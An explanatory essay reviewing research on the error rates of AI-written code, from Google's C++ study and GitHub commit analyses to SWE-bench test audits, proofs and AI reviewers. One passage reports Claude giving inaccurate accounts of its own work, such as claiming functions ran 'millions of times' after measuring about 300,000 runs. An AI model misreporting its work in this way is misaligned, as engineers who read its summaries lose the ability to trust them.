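In Mind Matters' *AI Is a Long Way From Replacing Software Coders*, the economist Gary Smith and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk object to a common measure of AI programming ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Length here means the time the task takes a human. When Smith and Funk wrote, this horizon was doubling about every seven months. They argue that 50% is far too low for real work in which errors are costly, and that even 99% or 99.9% might be too low.

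That is hard to dispute as a rule for releasing software. But METR uses the 50% line to compare models, and a doubling time can be informative even if nobody would ship code that fails half the time. Smith and Funk suspect that a stricter line would have made progress look slower. The passage they quote from METR doesn't support this. METR writes there that models soon reach the top of individual benchmarks and that researchers lack a common scale for very different models, but doesn't discuss the choice of 50%.

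A success rate also leaves out whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose one agent fails at half its attempts, but a test exposes every failure. The programmer reruns the agent after each failure and needs two attempts per task on average, which takes some extra computing time. A second agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, but its failures look exactly like its successes, so over 10,000 changes it puts about ten unnoticed errors into production. For a payroll system, the first agent could be the safer choice.

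Evans speculated that models might converge on being right 99.99% of the time, in which case it wouldn't necessarily matter whether they understand anything. At 10,000 changes a year, that would leave one error a year before any checks. This would be excellent for a shop's software, but if the software controlled a radiation machine, people would still want to find the faulty change.

Smith and Funk do have an argument about noticing failures. They say models often can't find errors of logic because they don't understand what the code is for, so people have to debug it, which is harder than debugging code they wrote themselves. They cite a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had saved them time. They typed less but spent more time writing prompts, reviewing and debugging.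 The trial used tools running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7, long before the improvement Karpathy noticed in December 2025, so the 19% is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistaken belief is a better reason for caution, because firms often judge these tools by asking the people who use them.

### Do people and models make different mistakes?

Chacón Sartori argues that AI errors differ in kind from human errors, even when the code looks alike, because human errors come from how people think and AI errors come from statistical prediction. If he is right, the premise that people err too is less reassuring, since firms have spent decades building checks for human mistakes.

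He gives several reasons. A model can produce valid code without understanding why it works, so the logic may be inconsistent. It can repeat insecure habits common in its training data and miss a type of attack that the data hardly covers. It can take in only a limited amount of text, so its code may be right for one file and wrong for the project. The same request can produce different code each time, and nobody can trace why the model made a particular mistake. A programmer can often reconstruct what they were thinking, ask a colleague and learn from the answer. But a programmer can plant a vulnerability on purpose, which he thinks a model does only if someone has tampered with its training.

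From this he concludes that firms should test AI-written code for the weaknesses typical of AI, rather than assume their usual checks are enough. The advice is sensible, but the paper contains no data on errors. Its one practical test is a long prompt, which he wrote with the help of a language model, asking for a program that assigns tasks to many workers at once. He reports that leading models of 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed it badly. He doesn't say how often he ran the test or how human programmers did on it, though he concedes that it would challenge experts too.

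The reasoning also has a gap, because different causes can produce the same error. A tired programmer and a language model can both type `>` where the shop needs `>=`, and the same test catches both. In one of Chacón Sartori's examples, faulty training data leads a model to use a Python command in C++, another programming language. A person would be unlikely to do this repeatedly, so the cause is peculiar to AI, but the programmer's tools would normally reject the code at once.

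Whether an error came from a person or an AI matters if it affects the chance that reviewers catch it. Reviewers who look hardest where people usually make mistakes may miss more of the AI's errors. The AI's errors could then do more damage even if AI and human programmers made equally many. This is possible, but the paper has no measurements to show it.

### Why did firms adopt it so fast?

Firms have been quick to let AI write production code. At Google, for example, AI's share of new code tripled in eighteen months. If production code is as unforgiving as Karpathy says, firms should have been slower to do this.

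Perhaps the checks work. Karpathy's forecast was about agents that could replace an employee, but the agents that spread were supervised by an engineer. On this reading, he was right about the danger but underestimated how useful a fallible agent could be when tests and reviewers check its work before it reaches customers.

Firms may instead know that errors are getting through and accept the losses, perhaps because they save more than the errors cost or because customers are paying for them. Developers have not waited until they trust the tools to use them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* summarises, 84% used AI tools for programming or intended to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it. But developers who distrust the output may check it more carefully, so these figures fit either explanation.

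The harm may also still be to come. Expensive errors can be so rare that several years without one would prove little, as with the firm that merges 10,000 changes a year. Code that agents have written since December 2025 has been running for less than a year.

More than one of these explanations could be true, even within a single firm. Its reviewers might catch nearly every error in the payment code, its managers might tolerate bugs in the help pages, and its login system might contain a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet.

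## How often AI-written code is wrong

Google has compared AI-written and human-written code in the live systems behind its own products. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3.52 million changes that Google's engineers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Those changes cover many languages, but the paper compares quality only in C++, which firms use where speed matters.

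While engineers worked, Google's tools recorded whether a person or an AI produced each byte of code, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished code, which is hard to do reliably. AI's share of the code with a known author rose from 29% to 69% during the year.

For C++, the ratios of AI-generated to human-written code were as follows, where 1 would mean no difference:

- build failures: about 1.3
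- blocking review threads, meaning objections that the author must resolve before merging: 1.92
- reverts: about 0.9
- warnings about correctness and safety from automatic code checkers: 0.94

AI-generated changes failed more often than human-written ones at the build, the step that turns code into a program that can run. Reviewers also raised more objections to them, yet engineers reverted slightly fewer of them after merging. This would make sense if AI makes more mistakes than Google's engineers do and builds and reviews catch the extra ones.

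The length of the changes may explain part of the pattern. The median AI-generated change was 89 lines long and the median human one 33, and the ratios for builds, reviews and reverts are not adjusted for this difference. If reviewers' objections grew in proportion to length, AI-generated changes would draw about 2.7 times as many, so a ratio of 1.92 could even mean fewer objections per line. This calculation is rough because it uses medians. Longer changes also have more room for mistakes, which makes the revert ratio look better for AI.

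Tran and colleagues give ratios for reverts and build failures, but not the underlying rates. A ratio of 0.9 could mean nine reverts per 1,000 changes instead of ten, or 90 instead of 100. The study can therefore show how AI compares with Google's engineers, but not how often either is wrong.

### Acute and chronic costs

Tran and colleagues conclude that AI-generated code at Google causes chronic rather than acute problems. An acute problem would be a broken release that engineers have to withdraw. Chronic problems are smaller but recur, such as code that is harder to maintain or uses more computing power every time it runs.

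They base this on the low revert ratio and on how much computing power the code uses. Over the year, processor use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level in functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) that AI mostly wrote, and to about 1.25 times in functions that people mostly wrote, a relative difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively, a difference of about 8%. These figures compare growth in different functions, so some of the gap could come from what the functions do.

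This is plausibly because the AI-generated C++ contained about twice as many loops, which repeat a step, and made less use of libraries, the ready-made code that specialists have already tuned for speed. The AI's own version can give the right answer and still take longer. The paper gives inconsistent figures for library calls, which are 30–40% lower according to its text but about 60% lower according to its ratio of about 0.4.

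In a trial with 50 functions, the researchers told a model which inefficient habits to avoid. Warnings about those habits fell by 11.1%, and an efficiency score rose from 0.294 to 0.385. The researchers take this as a sign that better instructions can fix much of the problem. But a score of 0.5 means the code is as efficient as the original, so even the improved versions were worse than the original more often than they were better.

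The evidence that acute harm is low is weaker. Even when engineers notice a problem, they may find it easier to fix the code than to revert it. If the web shop discovered the wrong `>` in its discount rule, it would probably add the missing `=` in a new change, which wouldn't count as a revert. The revert ratio also doesn't measure how much harm each error did.

In the same study, sanitizers, which check a running program for faults such as misuse of memory, reported problems about 1.3 times as often in AI-generated changes, although AI did slightly better when tools inspected the text of the code. The 1.3 ratio doesn't account for the length of the changes either, but it is a reason not to treat 0.94 as proof that AI writes safer C++.

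The comparison is also observational. Engineers chose when to use AI, and may have kept the hardest work for themselves. Google's AI tools changed during the year, and the data don't show which model wrote which code. Google was also studying itself, and it sells AI models. It has invested heavily in checking its code, so at a firm with weaker checks, more of the errors that Google caught might have reached customers.

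### What the checkers count

The ratio of 0.94 comes from *static analysis*, in which software inspects code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble. Such a checker can detect an unused variable, but not the shop's wrong `>`.

Some of the warnings have little to do with whether the code produces correct results. At Google, two kinds of warning accounted for 82% of the areas where AI-generated C++ did worse. One was about needless copying of data, and the other was almost entirely about how files list the other files they need and where they place definitions.

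Most warnings in open-source projects also concern housekeeping. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects. A *commit* is one saved step in a project's history, and a change can contain several. Each commit in the study was labelled as written or co-written by an AI assistant, such as Copilot or Claude. The researchers ran static analysis on the affected files just before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the commit only if the issue was new and was on a line the commit had altered.

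About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, but this isn't AI's error rate, because 89.3% of the 484,366 issues were *code smells*, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it do anything wrong. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. About 0.5% of commits introduced a correctness issue and 1.7% a security issue.

The correctness issues were also clustered, with 28,931 of them in 1,650 commits. Most of these issues came from using a name that the program had never defined. In Python, a program with this error can start normally and crash only when it reaches the faulty line. The AI agent Devin left such an error in Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, by passing a variable called `cache` that wasn't defined there. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later, though a checker could have found it at once.

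Liu and colleagues also looked for each issue in the latest version of its project, and 22.7% were still there. The share was similar for issues from the last three months (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). If maintainers steadily worked through old issues, far fewer of the oldest ones should remain. Maintainers may fix the issues that bother them early and leave the rest, although the older and newer issues also come from different commits.

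The researchers counted an issue as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file, so an issue could disappear without anyone fixing it. Leaving an issue in place is also sometimes sensible, since an unused variable may never cause harm. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm. The automatic judgement of whether an issue had survived was wrong about as often.

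AI also cleaned up old code. The commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The agents seem better at tidying code than at making it secure, though people may also have asked them to tidy more often.

### Errors that never reach the commit

If an AI agent makes a mistake, runs a test and fixes the code before committing it, the project's commit history doesn't show the mistake. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) recovered some of these mistakes from the full transcripts of a project in which Claude wrote all the code and tests. The project produced a 21,000-line tool that works out message formats from Apple's compiled software.

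Leith could reconstruct 105 occasions on which Claude generated code and tests then ran. In 90 of them, the tests found nothing wrong. On the other 15, or 14.3%, Claude had made a real mistake that it corrected before committing:

- eight mistakes were in the new tests themselves
- three times, the code was right but Claude had forgotten to update an older test
- four mistakes were in the logic of the program

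So the program's own logic was wrong 3.8% of the time, about a quarter of the headline rate. Because this figure comes from only four cases, any rate from about 1.5% to 9% would fit the data.

Counting these defects took care because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail, then restored it. In the logs, this looks the same as making a mistake and fixing it. Leith had an AI read each episode to tell the two apart, then had a person check every episode the AI labelled a defect, which turned up two misclassifications.

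The 90 clean results are harder to interpret than the 15 mistakes. The same AI wrote the code and the tests, so if it misunderstood what the tool should do, both could contain the same mistake. For example, if it thought the shop's discount started above €100 rather than at €100, it could write code that charges €100 for a €100 order and a test that expects that price. The test would pass, and Leith would count the result as clean. The figures measure only how often Claude's code disagreed with Claude's tests, so any number of the clean results could contain an error shared by both.

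Leith also checked what Claude told the user about its work. Two AI models judged thousands of statements against the code and the project's records, and a person checked 400 of the verdicts. About 94% of simple factual claims and about 89% of diagnoses of a problem's cause were right. Because a reply usually contains several claims, between a fifth and a quarter of replies had at least one inaccuracy. In one reply, Claude wrote that certain functions ran "millions of times", although seconds earlier it had measured just under 300,000 runs for the busiest one. Errors like these matter most when an engineer reads an agent's summary instead of its code.

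### How often do programmers get it wrong?

Leith knows of no human rate to compare with the 14.3%. Programmers also make mistakes and fix them before they commit, but firms don't normally keep transcripts of this.

Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison because developers can use AI without labelling their commits, so a group of supposedly human commits could contain a lot of AI-written code. That is a good reason not to use recent unlabelled commits. But without a comparison, the 22.7% can't be used to tell whether projects clean up after AI less thoroughly than after people.

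One way around this problem is to ask an AI for code that a person has already written. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects. They gave each function's description and first line to AI models from three families, which wrote their own versions. They then ran the same checkers on the human and AI versions.

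The results depended heavily on the model and the language. In Java, the checkers flagged at least one defect in 34% of the human-written functions, 27% of Qwen2.5-Coder's and 70% of DeepSeek-Coder's. In Python, they flagged 55% of the human-written functions and 39% of those from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model.

The Python result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was a better programmer. Nearly half of all the warnings about human Python code came from one rule, against using parts of a program that its author marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break this rule deliberately. The AI versions were also only about half as long as the human ones, so the checkers had less to flag. When the researchers allowed for length, most of the connection between a function's complexity and its number of defects disappeared.

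Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Claude's functions drew 933 defect warnings in total and the human ones 947, which is practically a tie. The proportion of functions with at least one defect was similar too:

| Language | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% |

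These rates are far higher than ordinary programming would produce, because the researchers chose tasks on which code from at least two older models had drawn several warnings and shared a type of problem. This may put any AI at a disadvantage, since newer models could have the same weaknesses. On the other hand, the human functions came from real projects with long histories, whereas Claude wrote short, self-contained code in one attempt.

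Nobody checked whether any of these functions matched its description, so a function that returned the wrong price could have passed without a warning. The near tie shows that a recent model's code gets about as many defect warnings as human code on these tasks, but not whether it is correct as often.

Another way to get a human baseline is to follow projects before and after they adopt AI. A study by He and colleagues did this for 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. It used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in projects that adopted the tool with the change over the same period in similar projects that didn't. If complexity rose by 10% among the adopters and 4% among the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of six percentage points.

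According to Liu and colleagues, the study found that projects sped up only temporarily, while the increase in their code's complexity lasted. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of AI-written and human-written commits, because it accounts for changes that affected all projects. But it depends on the two groups being similar apart from their use of Cursor, and complex code isn't necessarily wrong.

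*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study and reports no results. Agents will fix old problems that people have already solved, without seeing the human fixes. The study will use only human fixes from before 2021, to keep AI-written code out of the human group. It will measure how easy the code is to maintain, but not its security or reliability, so the results won't provide a rate of harmful errors.

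### Security flaws

A program can do everything its users want and still be insecure, so a low rate of ordinary errors doesn't guarantee a low rate of security flaws. Estimates of how often AI introduces such flaws vary widely. Surikov's *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a report by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI by their authors, in which 12.1% of files had at least one detectable weakness. It is unclear from the summary whether this figure covers all the files or only those in Python, the language with the highest rates. In the commits that Liu and colleagues studied, the rate was 1.7%.

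These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. A security test typically sets tasks in which a flaw is easy to make, such as looking up a user in a database. A file on GitHub may contain only something harmless, such as a list of colours. A commit may alter only a few lines of a file, and Liu and colleagues counted only new issues on those lines. The studies also used different tools to find flaws. None of the three percentages measures the chance that an AI-written change will let an attacker in.

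In one case from Liu and colleagues' study, the checkers flagged code that Copilot wrote for Data Formulator, a Microsoft project. It put a user-supplied table name directly into a database command, so anyone who controlled that name could have added their own commands and perhaps read or altered data. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer replaced it. Many other flagged patterns are dangerous only if someone later connects them to input from strangers, and a flag doesn't show that attackers exploit the flaw.

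Surikov tested newer models on 26 Python tasks from an existing security benchmark. The tasks cover nine well-known weaknesses, including passwords written directly into the code. Four Claude models attempted every task repeatedly, and two scanners searched the results for flaws. The scanners found at least one in the following shares of first drafts:

- Claude Opus 4.8: 46%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 53%
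- Claude Sonnet 5: 65%
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 69%

The figure for Opus is almost the same as Wessling's 45%, but Surikov didn't repeat Wessling's test, so the match doesn't show that models have stopped improving. Wessling reported that newer and larger models were no more secure than others. Surikov found that Opus 4.8 did much better than the small Haiku model, but Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6. Upgrading to a newer model may therefore not make the code more secure, at least on risky tasks where the prompt doesn't mention security.

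The models could remove many of the flaws when they got more information. A second AI model reviewed each draft, and software added background on the weaknesses it found. When the programming model also received the scanners' reports, it reduced the number of findings by 29–69%, and 65–75% of the programs ended up with none. But across all the trials, 15–22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of flaw. The final pass rates may also make the repaired code look better than it is, because the same scanners produced the reports and judged the repairs.

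Surikov compared the models only with each other, but Improta and colleagues included a human baseline. Their comparison is less reassuring for security than for ordinary defects. On their 600 difficult tasks, the scanner flagged 30.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python, where the rates were 28.0% and 15.5%. The scanner reported serious findings in 15 of Claude's Python functions (7.5%) and three of the human ones (1.5%). In Java and C, Claude and the human programmers had about the same rate of serious findings.

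In the full set of functions, which used older models, the scanner flagged 3.0% of human functions in Java and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the AI versions. In C, however, human code had more high-severity findings than code from any of the models. C makes programmers manage memory by hand, and people wrote code that could overrun the memory set aside for it more often than the models did. Google's C++ checkers likewise gave AI-generated code 29% fewer warnings than human code about misusing memory that a program no longer controls. But in the C functions, some models wrote code that let outsiders run commands on the computer more often than people did.

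A team therefore can't apply a single rate of AI security flaws to all its software. For a Python web service, the evidence suggests that AI is more likely than a programmer to introduce a flaw that scanners can detect. In C, AI may change the types of flaws more than their number. Neither result includes flaws the scanners can't detect, such as a checkout that shows one customer another customer's order because nobody specified who may see it.

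The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Unit counted | Comparison | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | C++ changes at Google, and functions for computing costs | Human-written C++ at Google | AI-to-human ratios: build failures about 1.3, reverts about 0.9, correctness and safety warnings 0.94, blocking threads 1.92. Processor use grew about 5% more and memory use about 8% more. | How often either kind of code fails, how much harm it does, or whether AI caused the differences |
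| Liu and colleagues | Labelled AI commits and the issues they introduced | The same files before and after each commit, with no human baseline | About 9% of commits introduced an issue, and 22.7% of issues remained | Whether people introduce fewer issues or remove them sooner |
| He and colleagues, as Liu and colleagues report | 807 projects that adopted Cursor | Change relative to projects without Cursor | A temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity | Whether errors became more common |
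| Leith | 105 occasions on which Claude generated code in one project | None | 90 clean, 4 with defects in program logic | Errors that Claude's own tests missed, or rates in other projects |
| Improta and colleagues, full set | 787,562 functions, each with human and AI versions | Human versions of the same functions | More security findings for AI in Python and Java, but fewer severe ones in C | Whether the functions do what was asked, or how current models perform |
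| Improta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Functions for 600 difficult tasks | Human versions of the same functions | 933 defect warnings for Claude and 947 for people; security findings in 30.2% and 22.7% of functions | Rates in ordinary programming, or whether the functions work |
| Wessling, as Surikov reports | AI-written code samples | Different AI models | 45% failed security tests | How often changes in real projects contain a flaw |
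| Schreiber and Tippe, as Surikov reports | 7,703 files attributed to AI | Different AI tools and languages | A detectable weakness in 12.1% of files | Whether human-written files have fewer |
| Surikov | First drafts for 26 risky Python tasks | Four Claude models | At least one security finding in 46–69% of drafts | The rate on ordinary tasks, or how programmers would do |

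## What tests, proofs and reviewers catch

The studies so far count problems that a tool or a person noticed. The number of errors that reach customers depends on *d*, the share that the checks catch before release. *d* is harder to measure because an error that every check misses goes unrecorded until it causes a failure. Google's reviewers raised nearly twice as many blocking threads on AI-generated changes, but that ratio doesn't measure how many errors they overlooked.

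### A function that passes its tests

Suppose the web shop adds coupons. A customer now gets either ten percent off an order of €100 or more, or the value of a coupon, whichever saves more. An AI writes this function:

```
def price(total, coupon):
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total - coupon
```

The function comes with four tests. Without a coupon, orders of €150, €100 and €99 should cost €135, €90 and €99. With a €15 coupon, an order of €80 should cost €65. The function passes all four. The tests run every line, so their *coverage*, the share of the code they execute, is 100%.

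But the function applies both offers when it should apply only the better one. A customer with a €120 order and a €15 coupon should pay €105, but the function charges €93. It charges minus €5 for a €10 order with the same coupon, so the shop would owe the customer money.

If orders go up to €1,000 and coupons up to €50, there are about 51,000 combinations in whole euros, and the tests cover four of them. Programmers accept this because most combinations behave alike. The exceptions tend to occur where two rules interact, and anyone who had thought of testing such a case would probably have written the function correctly.

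*Property-based testing* searches for such cases automatically. The programmer writes a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs and checks whether any of them break it. A suitable rule here is that nobody saves more than the larger of the two offers. About 88% of random orders and coupons in this range break that rule, so the tool would find the error almost at once. Such tools usually then look for a simpler failing example, perhaps a €100 order with a €1 coupon, which should cost €90 but costs €89.

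Catching the negative price requires another rule, that no price is below zero. Only about 2.5% of random inputs break this rule, but a run of 100 inputs has a 92% chance of including at least one. Random inputs are much less likely to reveal the shop's original mistake, `>` instead of `>=`, because it affects only orders of exactly €100. A run of 100 random whole-euro amounts has about a 10% chance of including €100, and the chance falls to about 0.1% if the tool also varies the cents. A programmer who knows that the threshold matters should test €100 directly.

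Even with thousands of generated inputs, a test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is correct. Somebody had to know that the offers don't combine. If the person or AI writing the rule believed that customers get both, every input would pass.

A test also has to fail when the code is wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes in which agents tried to speed up slow code. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they would have passed even if the agent had fixed nothing. Of 30 merged changes, nine brought no significant gain on the main workload or made the code slower. Speed is harder to test than a calculated value such as a price, so tests for ordinary fixes may be better. A reviewer can easily check for this problem by running the new tests on the old code and making sure they fail.

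### Right answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

Benchmarks of AI programming also depend on tests, and researchers have examined those tests unusually closely. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI receives the problem report and the code, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests, which mostly come from the human developers' fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a solution that uses a different name fails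 before the tests check what the code does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

OpenAI looked where flaws were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others were sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the share of flawed problems at 5–10%.

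OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by humans classed 200 of 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and human engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks, and the supervised AI agents did so for 4.1%.

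Tests that are too strict make AI look worse than it is, and tests that are too weak make it look better. Weak tests are the more serious problem for a firm, because a wrong change that passes goes unnoticed and may become an escaped error. When a strict test fails a correct change, a programmer notices and loses some time.

Two groups have tried to measure how many of the AI-written changes that pass tests are wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Those tests rejected 19.78% of the passing changes from the top 30 agents. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to search for inputs on which a passing change and the human fix behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the problems, but it passed both the tests and this search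 on only 58.2%, so about 32% of its passing changes behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input.

Both methods judge the AI's change against the human fix, which may do things that nobody requested. Shen and colleagues examined 55 wrong changes, all from one project, Django, and found that in 32 of them the problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. If the same proportion held elsewhere, the 19.78% would fall to about 8%. The other cases would resemble the shop's refunds, where a programmer might have chosen €36 and the AI €28, but nobody had decided which was right.

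A change can also pass its tests and still be unfit to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, even after METR allowed for how strict they were with human work. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code in the project, and failing to solve the problem.

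Bad style isn't an error, so half is not an error rate. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. To allow for strictness, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Standards may have risen since then, but whether a change passes review evidently depends a good deal on who reviews it and when.

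### When two checks miss the same errors

Most firms use several checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose tests catch 80% of errors and reviewers also catch 80%. If their misses are independent, reviewers catch 80% of what the tests let through, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both. If reviewers miss exactly the errors that the tests miss, 20% get past both. For the firm with 500 errors a year, that is the difference between 20 escaped errors and 100. In between, the share that escapes is

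0.04 + 0.16 × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between the two checks' misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share can even drop below 4% if reviewers are especially good at finding what tests miss, which is a reason to have them concentrate on that.

Engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million inputs.

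Every version was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if each version had failed independently at its own rate. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Those students worked separately and still made overlapping mistakes. An AI that writes both the code and the tests is much more likely to make the same mistake in both, so Leith's 90 clean results could hide shared misreadings. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user has to check both the code and whether the tests capture the request. The tests can still catch slips, such as when an AI understands that the €120 order should cost €105 but gets the formula wrong.

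Using a different model for the second check might restore some independence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance on a question with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not shrink as models improve. But these were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the results are only weak evidence that two models would write the same bug.

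Song tested reviewers on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%, so adding a different model helped more than adding a second session of the same one.

If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 64%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3. With that correlation, two checks that each catch 80% of errors would let about 9% through, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. This partly supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI reviewers and AI programmers share blind spots, but the overlap here is far from complete.

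The 56.7% is a rough figure. Only ten of the texts were code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts. Other runs of the same pairing found as few as 44.7% of the errors. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and an error could count as found if a comment only named the right line. Nobody checked the matches by hand. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using two different ones.

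### What a proof covers

A test tries only some inputs, whereas *formal verification* uses logic to prove that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The specification must be written in a precise mathematical language. For the shop, it might state that the price is always the order total minus the larger of the discount and the coupon. The faulty function can't pass, because the price it returns for a €120 order with a €15 coupon contradicts the specification. A corrected function can pass, which proves that it follows the rule for every combination of order and coupon.

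However, under the same rule, a €10 order with a €15 coupon must cost minus €5. A proof that the code meets the specification would guarantee this result, and the shop would owe the customer €5.

Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon's cloud division, wrote formal specifications and proofs for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with AI doing most of the writing. They note that no proof can show that a specification matches what people wanted, and that their proofs cover only the new or altered functions. For everything those functions call, they relied on *axioms*, assumptions about how the existing code behaves, which they tested on many inputs but didn't prove.

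Finally, the proof applies to a copy of the program. The verifiers can't process ordinary Python, so an AI has to translate the change, and further checks have to show that the two versions agree. The paper's worked example is a bug that cuts off part of a chart. The verified copy in that example calculates with exact fractions, while Python programs normally use rounded numbers.

Some changes don't suit this kind of proof. When the researchers tried 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 failed under every verification system because the specifications couldn't express what the change did. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code. Others had side effects, which are things a function does besides returning a result. In the shop's code, a side effect could be writing a customer's address to a file that anyone can read.

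AI has become good at writing proofs. One of the verification systems was Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program checks step by step. With a correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 produced verified code and a matching change that passed the hidden tests on 93.6% of the 500 problems. Specifications also raised the share of problems on which it passed the hidden tests, whether or not it produced verified code, from 85.0% to about 95%, averaged over three verification systems. About a third of that gain came from learning which functions to change.

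The gain disappeared when the model had to write its own specifications, with results between 83.8% and 85.6%. On average, only 56% of those specifications passed an audit by other AI models. The specifications were usually right about the functions they described but left out part of the required behaviour. A specification for the shop's discount, for example, might omit refunds. Even when the change passed the hidden tests, the specification failed the audit about half the time. An AI's claim to have verified its own code is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct until somebody has checked the specification.

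The correct specifications came from a process that could see the human fix and the hidden tests, and a firm that commissions new code has neither. The problems are also small, with an average change of 14 lines, and old enough that OpenAI found models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory. So writing proofs no longer seems to be the main obstacle for small fixes, but the 93.6% is weak evidence about a new payroll system, where most of the work may be in getting the specification right. Reading the specification instead of the code doesn't always save much time either, since in the chart example it is nearly as long as the code.

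### What AI reviewers catch

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Two of the researchers work for a firm whose tool has an AI review every code change. All 90 changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but according to stronger tests and a later recheck, 55 were wrong and 35 were right. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole project, run code and write their own tests.

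Even the best reviewer, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Haiku at low effort accepted 78%. These changes had already passed one set of tests, so the reviewers would presumably catch a larger share of errors in general, but a firm needs its reviewers to find the errors that tests miss.

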